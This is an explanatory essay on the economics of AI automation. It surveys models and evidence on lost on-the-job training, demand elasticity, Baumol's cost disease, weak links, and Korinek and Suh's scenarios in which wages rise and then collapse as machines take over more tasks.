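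Ide describes the calculation as an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes that firms use AI only to replace novices, not to assist them, that no new junior roles appear, and that AI doesn't speed up innovation. It also assumes that every entry-level task teaches something. Automating tasks that teach nothing, which may include some of a junior lawyer's photocopying, would not harm growth.

The result is also sensitive to the inputs. If tacit knowledge accounted for a third of growth instead of 65%, the loss in the 30% case would fall from 0.35 to about 0.09 points. If AI took over 60% of entry-level tasks, the original formula would give a loss of about 0.74 points.

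There is some direct evidence that young workers benefit from working near experts. Emanuel and colleagues (2026), whom Ide cites, found that young software engineers who sat with experienced colleagues received more feedback and later wrote better code.

In a later version of the model, Ide shows that training can get worse even if every novice still finds a job. In one example, each expert's project needs 1.7 novices, so the best 59% of experts can employ all the novices. After further automation, each project needs only 1.2, and the novices spread across the best 83% of experts. Output immediately rises by 68%, because machines are more productive than novices and more experts can run projects. But some novices now learn from less skilled experts and later pass on weaker skills. Three generations later, output is slightly lower than it would have been without the extra automation, and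 the gap keeps growing.

Novices would pay to keep their places with the best mentors, but they have no savings and can't borrow against what they will earn as experts. The most they can offer is to work for nothing. The best experts therefore ignore part of the value of the training they provide and buy machines even when the lost training is worth more than the machines save. Ide suggests subsidising junior jobs that offer good mentoring, or taxing some entry-level automation.

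Automation can also improve training if it frees enough of an expert's time. A partner who needs half as many juniors per case but can handle three times as many cases will take on 50% more juniors. Ide finds that this effect can outweigh the loss of junior positions when machines are much more productive than novices and need much less supervision. Ide sees little sign of this so far in early evidence on entry-level hiring, though that evidence doesn't show which mentors the displaced juniors end up with.

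AI could also make up for some of the missing experience by advising people who never acquired it. In Ide's model, such assistants help poorly trained experts but also give novices less reason to learn from people.

Lost training reduces output only as long as the economy needs human experts. If AI eventually does the work of both novices and experts, failing to train a generation of lawyers would have little effect on growth, though it would still greatly affect the people who had hoped to become lawyers. Ide expects much tacit knowledge to remain valuable, because someone will still have to judge when AI's output is reliable.

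## Demand for cheaper services, new kinds of work, and work people want from people

Even an economy that still needs human experts may need fewer of them, depending on how much of their work people want to buy.

### When a lower price creates jobs

Suppose AI lets lawyers do g times as much work in an hour, and competition between firms lowers the price to 1/g of what it was. How much more work clients then buy depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. If ε is the same at every price, clients buy g^ε times as much. Each lawyer also does g times as much, so the number of lawyers changes by a factor of

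g^ε / g = g^(ε − 1).

If productivity doubles, the profession ends up with 1.41 times as many jobs when the elasticity is 1.5, and 0.71 times as many when it is 0.5. At an elasticity of exactly 1, the extra sales use up all the time the lawyers save, so employment doesn't change.

Larger productivity gains widen the gap between employment under elastic and inelastic demand. Imas imagines a firm with ten workers who each make one calculator a day. If each could make ten but customers wanted no more calculators than before, nine workers would lose their jobs. With a demand elasticity of 1.5, the firm would grow to about 32 workers, and with an elasticity of 0.5 it would shrink to about three.

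The formula's assumption that the price falls as fast as productivity rises is too favourable to workers, because it holds only if labour is the whole cost. Suppose lawyers' pay makes up half of what a client spends on a case, with the rest going on offices, insurance and court fees. Doubling the lawyers' productivity then lowers the cost of a case by only a quarter. With an elasticity of 1.5, clients bring 54% more cases, but the number of lawyers still falls by 23%. Keeping all the lawyers employed would require an elasticity of about 2.4, or more if firms kept part of the saving as profit.

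### Cloth, steel and cars

An industry's elasticity can change over time. The economist James Bessen has studied how this happened in three American industries. In 1958, US mills that wove cotton and synthetic cloth employed more than 300,000 production workers, and the steel industry more than 500,000. By 2011, these numbers had fallen to 16,000 and 100,000. But Bessen (2019) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* that both industries had previously added workers for decades while their machines improved rapidly. During the nineteenth century, output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, but Americans' consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold.

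Bessen explains the turn from growth to decline by the different values that people place on different uses of a product. Someone who can barely afford cloth buys a first set of clothes, and considers curtains only when cloth becomes cheap. When the price is high, each price cut makes many new uses worthwhile. Later, few uses remain. If F(p) is the share of all possible uses that are worth less than the price p, and f(p) is the density of uses worth exactly p, then people buy for a share 1 − F(p) of uses, and the elasticity is

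ε = p × f(p) / [1 − F(p)].

Suppose people have many possible uses for a lawyer's letter, with values spread evenly between nothing and £100. The elasticity is then p/(100 − p), where p is the price in pounds. It is 4 at a price of £80, 1 at £50 and 0.25 at £20. In the table, lawyers' productivity doubles from each row to the next, and the price halves.

| Price of a letter | Share of possible uses that people pay for | Jobs (first row = 100) |
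|---|---|---|
| £80 | 20% | 100 |
| £40 | 60% | 150 |
| £20 | 80% | 100 |
| £10 | 90% | 56 |
| £5 | 95% | 30 |

The first doubling of productivity increases the number of jobs by half, and the second brings it back to its original level. After the fourth doubling, 70% of the original jobs are gone, although people buy almost five times as many letters as at the start.

Bessen's estimates for the three industries show the same decline in elasticity.

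| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

He calls these estimates very rough. His model fits the history of demand closely, but it covers only three industries, all making physical goods, and he warns that nothing guarantees markets for AI will behave the same way. Foreign competition also caused some of the later job losses in textiles and steel.

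Still, the model is a reason to ask how many people want a profession's services but can't afford them at today's price. Probably a great many people want a lawyer but can't afford one, and software has had this kind of unmet demand for decades. GlobeSt, a property news site, summarises an argument by the Financial Times columnist John Burn-Murdoch that better tools have cut the cost of software since the 1990s, and that demand grew even faster, so the number of developers rose. He contrasts this with US manufacturing, where people already had most of what they wanted. Employment there fell from 19.5 million in July 1979 to 12.6 million in March 2026, partly because of automation and partly because of global competition.

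According to Bessen, faster technical change creates jobs faster, as long as demand is elastic and people remain part of the work. That is correct, but faster change also means that demand stops being elastic sooner. A lawyer could spend most of a career in the growing phase if it takes 25 years to move down one row of the table above, but if it takes two years, a lawyer who qualifies at 30 would see both the boom and the decline before turning 37.

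Bessen therefore limits his argument to the next ten or twenty years. After that, he thinks markets may become saturated and AI may completely replace people in many more occupations, where demand elasticity would then no longer matter. He expected complete replacement to be rare until then because it had been rare before. Of 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, he found only one, lift operator, that had disappeared by 2010 mainly because of automation. But he was also judging by the AI of the late 2010s, which failed badly at many tasks that current models do well.

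### Bank tellers and radiologists

Bank tellers are the usual example of workers whose jobs survived a machine that seemed designed to replace them. Cash machines reduced the number of tellers each branch needed, but they also made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them (Fortune, 2026). US teller employment stayed broadly stable from 1980 to 2010. Bessen collected the original figures, and Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015) notes that the number of tellers rose slightly as the machines spread. If each branch needed 12 tellers instead of 20, for example, a bank would have to open two-thirds more branches to keep everyone employed.

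This arrangement ended when smartphones let customers bank from home, because they then needed fewer branches, however cheap a branch was to run. The University of Michigan's *Automated Teller Machine* reports that teller jobs fell 15% between 2022 and 2023 alone.

Bessen's model applies only if the product has no close substitute that is becoming much cheaper, and this assumption explains the difference. The cash machine made a branch cheaper to run, while the phone gave customers an alternative to visiting one. AI could affect lawyers in both ways. A tool that helps a law firm draft contracts makes the firm cheaper to hire and may bring it more clients. A tool that drafts contracts directly for clients competes with the firm, so the number of contracts can rise sharply while the number of lawyers falls.

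With less cash to count, tellers also spent more time selling and advising, and the Michigan page mentions some evidence that banks hired more graduates as tellers and paid them more. That pay gain may not have lasted. According to the Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller*, the newer roles replacing traditional teller jobs paid nearly $70,000 a year when they appeared in the early 2010s and now pay about $52,000.

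Demand kept teller employment stable for thirty years, which was most of a career for someone who started in 1980, but it didn't protect the tellers who came later.

Radiologists are still in the favourable phase. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training them (Jones 2026, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*). The United States now has more radiologists than it did then, and they earn more. In 2025, US training programmes in diagnostic radiology offered a record 1,208 places. Radiologists earn an average of $520,000, the second-highest income of any medical specialty, according to GlobeSt. This has happened even though US regulators have approved more than 870 AI tools for radiology, by Imas's count.

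AI can't have lowered the price of scans much by making them cheaper to read. Reading is only part of a scan's cost, along with the scanner, the technicians and the building, and insured patients pay only part of the bill. Demand for scans, and so for radiologists, has probably grown for other reasons, such as an ageing population. Regulation and insurance rules also keep a radiologist involved even where AI could work alone. Training places limit how many people can enter the profession, which helps to keep pay high.

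So radiology shows that growing demand can more than offset the labor saved by partial automation for at least a decade. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if a hospital could legally and safely use AI without a radiologist. Jones makes the same distinction, using radiologists to illustrate how automating most of a job can raise pay and Uber drivers to illustrate how automating all of it lowers pay.

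Elastic demand is the only mechanism in this section that directly preserves existing professions, because when a service gets cheaper, customers buy more of it from the same kind of worker. Once they have as much of the service as they want, they spend the savings on something else.

### Baumol's cost disease

In 1967, the economist William Baumol observed that industries with rapid productivity growth tend to become a smaller part of the economy, while industries that improve slowly become a larger part. Farms, for example, produce far more than they used to, but farming's share of income and employment has been falling towards zero.

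Suppose a worker can either assemble one phone or give ten haircuts in a day, and earns £100 for either. A phone costs £100 and a haircut costs £10. Phone assembly then becomes ten times as productive. If the daily wage remains £100, the price of a phone falls to £10. A haircut still costs £10, so its price has risen from a tenth of the price of a phone to the same price, though barbers work exactly as before. If people buy twice as many phones, they spend 80% less on them, and the industry needs only a fifth of its workers. The others can move to cutting hair or to producing anything else that customers buy with the money they save.

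Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, a name that describes it as customers see it, as a rising cost. For barbers it is a pay rise, because a day's wage now buys ten phones instead of one.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones combine Baumol's observation with the task-based models. They suggest that growth may depend more on tasks that are essential and hard to improve than on what an economy does well. Jones calls such tasks "weak links". He notes that a desktop computer gives its user 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but does not make the user 100 million times as productive. Computers can invert matrices very quickly, he writes, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

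### Making half of all tasks free

A simple case shows how large the effect on pay could be. Suppose the economy consists of two equally important groups of tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, is 0.5. Output is then

Y = 1 / (0.5/x + 0.5/z),

where x is the amount of each task in the first group and z is the amount of each task in the second. At the start, people do everything, half of them in each group. Both x and z are 1, so output is 1.

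If AI does the first group of tasks in unlimited quantities for free, the term 0.5/x disappears and output becomes 2z. If the workers who did those tasks then do nothing and the rest carry on as before, z is still 1 and output doubles. If the displaced workers all move to the second group of tasks, z rises to 2 and output quadruples.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give a general formula for the case in which nobody moves. If the tasks that become free account for a share s of total spending, output rises by a factor of

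[1 / (1 − s)]^(σ / (1 − σ)).

Since the automated tasks cost nothing, all the income goes to people who do the other tasks. If nobody moves, half the workforce shares an output of 2, so each of them earns four times the original wage. If everyone moves, the whole workforce shares an output of 4, and each worker again earns four times the original wage. People who were already in the second group therefore gain the same amount either way. The others earn four times as much as before if they can move and nothing if they can't, so a lawyer in the first group would benefit from Baumol's effect by leaving the law.

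The gain in output is much smaller when AI makes a smaller share of tasks free. Software accounts for about 2% of US income, so unlimited free software would raise output by about 2% if σ is 0.5. Jones and Tonetti also consider free cognitive work, which they take to be a third of the economy. Their formula gives a gain of 50% if σ is 0.5, but only 19% if σ is 0.3, the value they prefer. If σ is 0.75, output more than triples. These figures leave out anything displaced workers would produce in new jobs.

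The value of σ is therefore crucial, but hard to measure. *If AI is aligned, human labor may still be needed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites estimates of 0.5 to 0.7 for American manufacturing since 1970. Those estimates measure how easily firms substitute capital for labour, not how easily one task substitutes for another. Jones and Tonetti show that the two differ when firms can automate more tasks in response to higher wages.

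### What the past says about weak links

Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did about a third of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Over the same period, capital's share of income rose only from 35% to 42%. If this is right, people now do less than a fifth of the tasks but still receive 58% of the income. This is strong evidence for Baumol's effect, but it depends on an unusual measurement. The researchers asked ChatGPT to list essential tasks and judge when each one became automated, a step they call "heroic". Their lists also include only tasks that have existed throughout the period, so they leave out new kinds of work.

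The computer industry fits the same pattern. Computers have spread into nearly every workplace, but Jones's figures show that the information technology industry's share of US income has stayed below 5% since 1985, because prices fell about as fast as use grew.

Aghion and colleagues describe the future as a race between two effects of automation. Each newly automated task moves income from workers to the owners of machines. But as machines become more productive, their output gets cheaper and people spend a smaller share of their income on it. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, the two effects can balance. In one of their simulations, workers receive about two-thirds of income even as the share of tasks they do approaches zero.

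That result depends on there always being some tasks left for people. Jones and Tonetti simulate three possibilities. If people always keep a few per cent of the tasks, workers' share of income eventually rises to 100%. If machines eventually do everything, it falls to zero. If the human share of tasks shrinks forever without reaching zero, workers keep a little under two-thirds of income. When the simulation continues past trends, economic growth is almost identical in all three cases for the next 75 years. So we can't tell which of these futures we are heading for from the long record of steady growth and stable labour shares that defenders of the weak-links argument like to cite.

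### Would the last bottleneck be a person?

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) traces much of the disagreement about AI and growth to weak links, which economists treat as a serious constraint. On the other side, the blogger Bayesian Investor accepts in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) that bottlenecks exist but expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest of Jones's scenarios.

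The growth forecast is speculative. It rests partly on Bayesian Investor's expectation that most of the weak links after 2030 will be things like energy. People may still care for dementia patients and play sport, but companies can build more factories and data centres without either. In the example above, wages quadrupled because only human work was still scarce, but if energy is scarce instead, the income goes to whoever owns the power stations.

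This objection is stronger for production than for consumption. A factory doesn't need carers, but its customers may, and they will have more money to spend. Thompson and colleagues point out that as people get richer, they shift their spending towards health care, education and entertainment. Those industries employ many skilled workers today. The shift helps those workers only while AI can't provide the same services. A private tutor, for example, may face more competition from AI than an electrician does.

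Jones and Tonetti suggest that people will probably still do some tasks for several decades, such as helping a confused dementia patient through the night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and negotiating a delicate business deal. The list includes electricians' work, and lawyers may find a place on it as negotiators, but little on it resembles what programmers or radiologists do now. Weak links can support work in general, but the professions that benefit are those automated last.

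### Jobs that don't exist yet

Some of the work people move into may be new, as it was in the decades Acemoglu and Restrepo studied. Bessen observes that past predictions of technological unemployment consistently missed major new uses of technology. Online shopping, for instance, closed many shops but created a lot of work in warehouses and delivery.

More recent history is less reassuring. *If AI is aligned, human labor may still be needed* cites later work by Acemoglu and Restrepo, from 2019, which found that over the previous 30 years machines had displaced workers faster and new work had appeared more slowly, so the slowdown in new work began before language models arrived.

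A deeper objection is that new jobs may consist entirely of old tasks. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides work into "atomistic tasks", which are much smaller than the tasks in occupational catalogues. Its example is prompt engineering, the job of writing instructions for AI systems. A prompt engineer decides what the output should look like, writes an instruction, enters it, reads the result, judges it, decides whether to try again and shares the final version. People did each of these things long before there were AI systems to instruct. If AI can already do all the atomistic tasks in a new job, it may be able to do the job as soon as someone invents it.

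Jones and Tonetti also keep the set of tasks fixed, but for a different reason. In an economy of weak links, adding another essential task can reduce output, because that task can hold up all the others. They therefore treat innovations as new ways of doing old tasks. Tilling the soil, for example, remained the same task as farmers went from working by hand to using an ox and plough, and then a satellite-guided tractor.

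A job involves more than doing each of its elements, because someone has to notice which elements a new situation calls for and keep track of them all, although Korinek and Suh would count this planning as another element. People may also have an early advantage in new work, since AI has had no examples of it to learn from. How long this advantage lasts depends on the technology. A machine built in 1980 couldn't do a job invented in 1990 unless engineers redesigned it, whereas a general-purpose model can attempt a new job on the day it appears. The historical rate at which new tasks created employment is therefore a weak guide to the future, even if new tasks keep arriving as fast as before.

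The LessWrong post suggests that this objection might not apply to the work of specifying what to produce. Its author argues that AI may eventually carry out all production, but that people will still have to specify what they want. In the author's analysis of US data, the number of jobs involving a lot of management grew by 20 million over the past two decades, compared with 5 million for other jobs. In occupations more exposed to AI, work that involved more specifying also tended to earn a larger premium.

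The author calls these results illustrative, and they are weak evidence about current AI because the exposure scores come from 2021 and most of the job growth happened before people had chatbots. The need for human choices also doesn't guarantee anyone a salary. Shoppers decide what they want every day without being paid, and a company may need only a handful of people to set its goals.

Even when new work appears, it rarely helps the profession that lost the old work. Autor and Thompson warned that it tends to go to different people with different training.

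### When the person is part of the product

Thompson and colleagues object to Restrepo's idea of AGI because it is hard to imagine compute replacing athletes. Spectators care about human struggle and achievement, so a machine that ran faster would not be a better athlete. Chess supports their point, because computers have beaten the best human players for decades and people still watch humans play.

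Restrepo gives the example of therapy, where clients may value the human touch. He argues that with enough compute, an AI therapist could be good enough in other ways to outweigh it. For instance, a client who would prefer a person might still choose an AI that is available at any hour, remembers every previous conversation and costs almost nothing.

Therapy and sport differ in what the customer is buying. A therapist's client wants to feel better, and human company is one of several things that may help, whereas a spectator wants to watch a person compete, which a better machine can't provide. Most skilled work seems closer to therapy than to sport, and much of it involves less human contact. Many patients never meet the radiologist who reads their scan, and someone who hires an electrician mainly wants the lights to work.

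Whether such preferences could employ many people again depends on σ, here between human services and everything else. Suppose people spend 5% of their income on services they want from a person, and AI makes everything else 100 times cheaper relative to those services. If σ is 0.5, the share of spending on human services rises to about 34%. If σ is 1.5, it falls to about 0.5%, because people replace expensive concerts and conversation with cheap AI entertainment and company. Jones hopes that richer societies will choose to value experiences that involve people, such as music, art and sport. That hope is reasonable, but a taste for live music supports many jobs only if audiences want to see many different performers rather than the same few stars.

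Thompson and colleagues also concede that their objection may not matter much for Restrepo's wider conclusions. An economy can grow without limit even if athletes remain irreplaceable, as long as AI can do enough of the other work. In their example, the value of an extra hour of the remaining human work stays below a fixed limit however large the economy becomes. Athletes would keep their jobs but might not share much of the growth.

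A society can also reserve work for people by law or custom. Korinek and Suh mention priests, judges and lawmakers, and they find that enough jobs of this kind can keep wages rising even when full automation is possible. Legal protection is stronger than a customer's preference because it also binds people who would rather have the machine, such as a defendant who trusts an AI judge more than a human one.

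Of all the sources of demand for human work, people's preference for dealing with a person protects professions most unevenly. It can preserve a judge's job as it is today while AI takes over the research that the judge's clerks used to do. Within the law, it protects advocates whom clients want in court more than lawyers who draft contracts, and clients may be willing to pay for a person only on the few occasions when they expect to meet one.

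## A model in which wages rise with automation and then collapse

Strong demand for human work supports wages as long as there are tasks that only people do. As those tasks run out in Korinek and Suh's model, wages rise for a long time, but they can then fall back to where they started even while some essential tasks still need people.

### How the model works

Korinek and Suh rank tasks by complexity, which they prefer to interpret as the amount of computing a machine needs to do the task. This ranking differs from one based on how difficult people find the tasks. Adding two numbers takes a computer a single operation, while walking over uneven ground takes a great many.

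Machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and this threshold rises steadily as computing improves. People can do any task. Below the threshold, a unit of capital does as much as a unit of labour. The tasks are complements, with σ below 1.

Let Φ be the share of tasks below the threshold, K the amount of capital, L the amount of labour and A the general level of productivity. Output is

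Y = A × [K^((σ−1)/σ) × Φ^(1/σ) + L^((σ−1)/σ) × (1−Φ)^(1/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)),

and the wage is

w = A^((σ−1)/σ) × (Y/L)^(1/σ) × (1−Φ)^(1/σ).

Both formulas hold as long as Φ is below K/(K+L). In that range, labour is scarce and a unit of it earns more than a unit of capital. Once Φ reaches K/(K+L), output is A × (K+L), and labour and capital both earn A per unit. As long as σ is above zero, labour stops being scarce at the same stage of automation, however strongly the tasks complement one another.

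### Ten units of capital for each worker

One of the paper's examples has ten units of capital, one unit of labour and a σ of 0.2. The table gives the results of the formulas when A is 1.

| Share of tasks automated | Output | Wage | Return on a unit of capital | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0.00 | 100% |
| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 | 0.07 | 91% |
| 82% | 8.2 | 6.8 | 0.13 | 84% |
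| 85% | 9.5 | 6.0 | 0.35 | 63% |
| 88% | 10.7 | 3.4 | 0.72 | 32% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 | 0.94 | 14% |
| 91% (10/11) | 11.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 9% |

The wage peaks at about 6.8 when machines can do 82% of tasks. By the time machines can do 91%, it has fallen by 85% to 1, its level before any automation. Output by then is 11 times as high as at the start, but workers receive only an eleventh of it.

To see why, suppose the economy consists of 110 equally important tasks. At first, the worker does all of them, giving each 1/110 of her time. When machines take over half, she can spend twice as much time on each remaining task. The machines have spare capacity, so her tasks limit output, and nearly all the extra output goes to her in wages.

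When machines can do 100 tasks, each of those tasks gets a tenth of a unit of capital. The worker now has ten tasks and gives each a tenth of her time. Every task gets the same amount of work, so her tasks no longer limit output more than the machines' tasks do. An extra hour of her time is worth no more than an extra hour of a machine's, even though machines still can't do her ten tasks.

Complementarity therefore makes people valuable only while there is too little labour for the tasks that need it, and automation eases that shortage by letting people concentrate on fewer tasks. If complementarity is weaker, with σ at 0.5 instead of 0.2, the wage peaks earlier and lower, at about 4.7 when machines can do 70% of tasks, and then falls less steeply. It still returns to 1 when machines can do 91% of tasks.

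### The race between automation and capital

The example keeps the amount of capital fixed. In reality, automation attracts investment, and the extra capital makes labour scarce again. With 100 units of capital instead of ten, labour stays scarce until machines can do 99% of tasks, and the wage when machines can do 90% is 17.8 instead of 1.6.

If capital were unlimited, the wage would be

A × (1−Φ)^(−1/(1−σ)).

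With σ at 0.2, this is 17.8 when machines can do 90% of tasks and 316 when they can do 99%. The wage rises without limit as Φ approaches 1. But if Φ reaches 1, the wage drops straight to A, because machines can then do every task. Korinek and Suh show that this drop happens regardless of how much people save.

Before that point, wages keep rising in the long run only if capital grows faster than the human share of tasks shrinks. If that share halves, people can do twice as much of each remaining task, so capital has to roughly double for labour to stay scarce.

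Under the paper's main assumptions, including σ = 0.5, capital in a nearly fully automated economy grows by 18% a year. If machines take over less than 9% of the remaining tasks each year, wages grow at about twice the rate of automation. Between 9% and 18%, faster automation slows wage growth. At 12%, for example, wages grow by 12% a year and output by 18%, so labour's share of income falls towards zero. (The paper's stated result is that the share rises to one, but this is apparently a misprint, since the derivation gives zero.) If automation exceeds 18% a year, wages collapse.

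The 18% figure is very favorable to workers. If capital could grow by only 5% a year, wages would collapse whenever machines took over more than 5% of the remaining tasks each year.

More recent work also finds that investment can determine whether wages rise or fall. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, models the US economy up to 2030. In its most extreme scenario, AI performs 30% of the economy's tasks by then, including about half of those that office workers, managers and professionals do. If a 1% increase in the price of renting capital leads to only 1% more capital, the average wage is 9% lower than it would have been without AI. If it leads to 3% more, the average wage is 10% higher. If firms can rent as much capital as they want at an unchanged price, the average wage is 30% higher.

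*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* also points out that workers' savings finance part of this capital, and that those savings shrink if automation reduces what workers earn. Very rapid automation could therefore reduce its own funding. This limit no longer applies at what the paper calls "breakaway", when savings from the income of machines and their owners are enough to pay for further automation.

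### Four scenarios

Korinek and Suh simulate four futures. All start with machines doing 61% of tasks and workers receiving 66% of income.

| Scenario | Tasks left to people | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by 1% a year but never run out | Rise by about 2% a year |
| AGI in 20 years | Run out after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| AGI in five years | Run out after five years | Collapse after about three years |
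| Burst of automation | Shrink rapidly at first, but a long tail remains | Collapse, then start to recover around year nine |

The two dates for AGI come from Geoffrey Hinton, who said in May 2023 that it might arrive within 5 to 20 years. In both scenarios, wages settle almost two-thirds below their starting level, while output eventually grows by 18% a year.

If all tasks are automated by a certain date, no rate of investment can prevent wages from collapsing. In the two AGI scenarios, the share of tasks left to people falls in a straight line to zero. Machines take over a tenth of the remaining tasks in a year when ten years are left, and half when two years are left. This rate keeps rising until it exceeds the growth rate of capital.

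Korinek and Suh's fourth scenario is the most interesting for skilled workers because AI rapidly automates cognitive jobs and then slows down when it reaches harder tasks. Wages collapse because there is not yet enough capital to make the remaining human work scarce. They start growing again once investment catches up. A lawyer who was 55 when wages collapsed might have retired by then, and the recovery might benefit other occupations.

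In *Scenario Planning for an AGI Future*, an article for the International Monetary Fund, Korinek (2023) gave each of the first three scenarios a probability of more than 10%. He also listed reasons automation might lag behind what the technology can do, including regulation, slow-moving organisations and chip shortages.

### Is there a limit to the complexity of human work?

The business-as-usual and AGI scenarios differ mainly in whether human tasks have a maximum complexity. If they do, the steadily rising level of complexity that can be automated eventually passes that maximum, and wages collapse. Otherwise, some tasks are always left for people.

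Even if task complexity has no limit, wages keep rising only if there are enough highly complex tasks. The full text of Korinek and Suh's paper, from March 2024, requires a "sufficiently thick" tail of these tasks, while the abstract published with the National Bureau of Economic Research requires automation to proceed "sufficiently slowly". The two conditions are equivalent in the model because the level of complexity that machines can handle rises at a steady rate, so the more highly complex tasks there are, the more slowly machines automate them.

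The case for unlimited complexity rests mostly on history. Workers who lost tasks to machines have generally moved on to more complex ones. Nottingham, in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, is attracted by the idea that work keeps dividing into finer specialities. Many people now do narrow versions of work once done by scribes or philosophers, whose occupations used to make up less than 1% of all tasks. Someone listing human tasks in the Middle Ages would have missed most of today's professional work.

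The argument that tasks have a maximum complexity starts from the human brain, which can perform only a finite amount of computation. A finite amount of computing is therefore enough, in principle, for anything a person can do. Korinek notes that the computing used to train the most advanced AI systems had doubled every six months over the previous decade. Korinek and Suh argue that new jobs only recombine basic tasks that people already do. If they are right, a long history of new jobs doesn't show that tasks can become more complex without limit.

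The argument from the brain is a convincing case that a limit exists, but it gives little basis for predicting when machines will reach it. Engineers can know that a certain amount of computing is sufficient without knowing how to use it. If they need another 200 years to work that out, today's lawyers are effectively in the business-as-usual scenario.

The assumption that task complexity has no limit is hard to take literally, however. Unlimited complexity helps workers only if people can do the most complex tasks, and the basic model assumes that everyone can do every task. When Korinek and Suh instead limit how complex a task each worker can do, all labour eventually stops being scarce unless there is no limit to how skilled the best workers can be. So the optimistic case needs either a supply of difficult work that people can do, lasting for as long as we care about, or a decision to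 reserve some work for people.

### Minerals, research and compute

Even an endless supply of complex tasks may not be enough if production also needs something that investment can't create, such as land or minerals. Korinek and Suh add such a factor, M, by changing output to

Y = A × (combined output of all tasks)^α × M^(1−α).

Suppose M receives 10% of income, so that α is 0.9, and everything else is as in the business-as-usual scenario. Wages now peak after about ten years, and labour stops being scarce after 25. The scarcity of M reduces the return on each additional machine until investment only replaces worn-out machines and capital stops growing. Meanwhile, the share of tasks left to people keeps shrinking.

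In the long run, a worker's wage equals the return on a machine that only just covers its cost. With the paper's figures for depreciation and people's impatience to consume, that wage is 0.14 in the model's units, compared with 0.5 after the collapse in the AGI scenarios. Barnett's argument about land reaches a similar conclusion, but there the cause is a growing number of AI workers.

These results assume that A, the general level of productivity, stays constant. Korinek and Suh also consider AI that raises A by automating research. After a collapse the wage equals A, so workers would still benefit from any increase in A.

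In a simplified version of the model, growth keeps accelerating without limit if

Γ / [(1−Φ) × (1−θ)] > 1.

Here Γ is the share of research tasks that machines can do, and θ measures how much existing knowledge helps or hinders further discoveries. If θ is −1, meaning that discoveries become considerably harder over time, and machines can do 80% of the tasks in ordinary production, they need to be able to do more than 40% of research tasks.

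This would rescue wages, but there are reasons to doubt that it would happen soon or last forever. Korinek and colleagues find that even in their extreme scenario, AI raises the stock of useful ideas by only 0.6% by 2030, because research still depends on physical tasks. They consider this a likely minimum, since their model leaves out some of the ways research and automation can speed each other up. Korinek and Suh expect fixed resources to eventually limit both production and research.

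A shortage of compute has a different effect, because people can build more of it. Suppose machines suddenly become able to do a large group of tasks, but there isn't enough compute yet to run them. People keep doing the tasks at first, and compute earns very high returns. As firms add compute, wages fall until machines have taken over all the new tasks. After that, more compute raises wages again, because everyone now works on the remaining tasks and benefits from the machines' extra output. The unusually high returns to owners of compute last only until there is enough of it, though Korinek and Suh say this may take a long time.

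### Reserved jobs and slower automation

A society might avoid the collapse by reserving some tasks for people. If it permanently reserves 1% of tasks, labour is scarce whenever there are more than 99 units of capital for each unit of labour. If it reserves 5%, the threshold falls to 19 units. In a rich, highly automated economy, even a small set of reserved jobs could support high wages, as long as displaced workers can do those jobs.

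Korinek and Suh call such jobs "nostalgic" and give two reasons the jobs may not last. If AI judges become clearly fairer and more consistent than human ones, insisting on a human judge will be hard to defend. And if robots become hard to tell apart from people, a congregation may not know whether its priest is human.

Governments could also slow automation down. In the scenario with AGI in 20 years, a government that wanted wages to grow as fast as possible would let automation run freely for 14 years and then hold it back. Under the paper's assumptions, wages would grow fastest in the long run if 9% of the remaining tasks were automated each year. They would then grow by 18% a year instead of collapsing.

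Slowing automation gives up little output at first but eventually gives up almost all the output that the economy could have produced. That is a strong argument for raising workers' incomes another way, such as letting automation continue and sharing the proceeds. A slowdown makes sense mainly if people don't trust governments to share the proceeds or if they value work for its own sake. Nottingham dislikes the idea of giving up growth to protect existing workers and would prefer to use AI to make people more capable.

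### A shrinking group of superstars

The model so far assumes that all workers are equally skilled. When Korinek and Suh let skills vary, automation affects workers one after another. Once the threshold passes the most complex task a worker can do, that worker becomes interchangeable with machines. The workers still above the threshold become scarcer and earn more. If there is no limit to how complex a task the best workers can do, an ever smaller group of superstars can earn ever higher wages while almost everyone else's pay collapses.

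Suppose half the workers in the earlier example can do only the tasks that machines can also do. When machines can do 80% of all tasks, the more skilled half earn 7.4 each, compared with 6.6 if every worker could do every task. The less skilled half compete with ten units of cheap capital and earn almost nothing.

The paper puts the pay of displaced workers at A, which is 1 in this example, but its equations imply that they earn the return on capital. That return stays far below A as long as capital is plentiful and automation is incomplete. The worst time for workers with the wrong skills may therefore come while the average wage is still rising, well before full automation.

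The model ranks skill by how hard tasks are to automate, so the superstars may not be today's high earners. An electrician who can rewire an old house may stay above the threshold longer than a lawyer who drafts contracts. Korinek and Suh add that workers with more human capital lose more when the threshold passes them. For example, a lawyer who drafts twice as fast as a colleague can earn twice as much until machines take over the work.

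### When machines and people are not interchangeable

The collapse depends on the assumption that a machine can perfectly replace a person in any task it can do. The forum post *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* argues that even if machines can do everything, wages can stay high if people still add something different.

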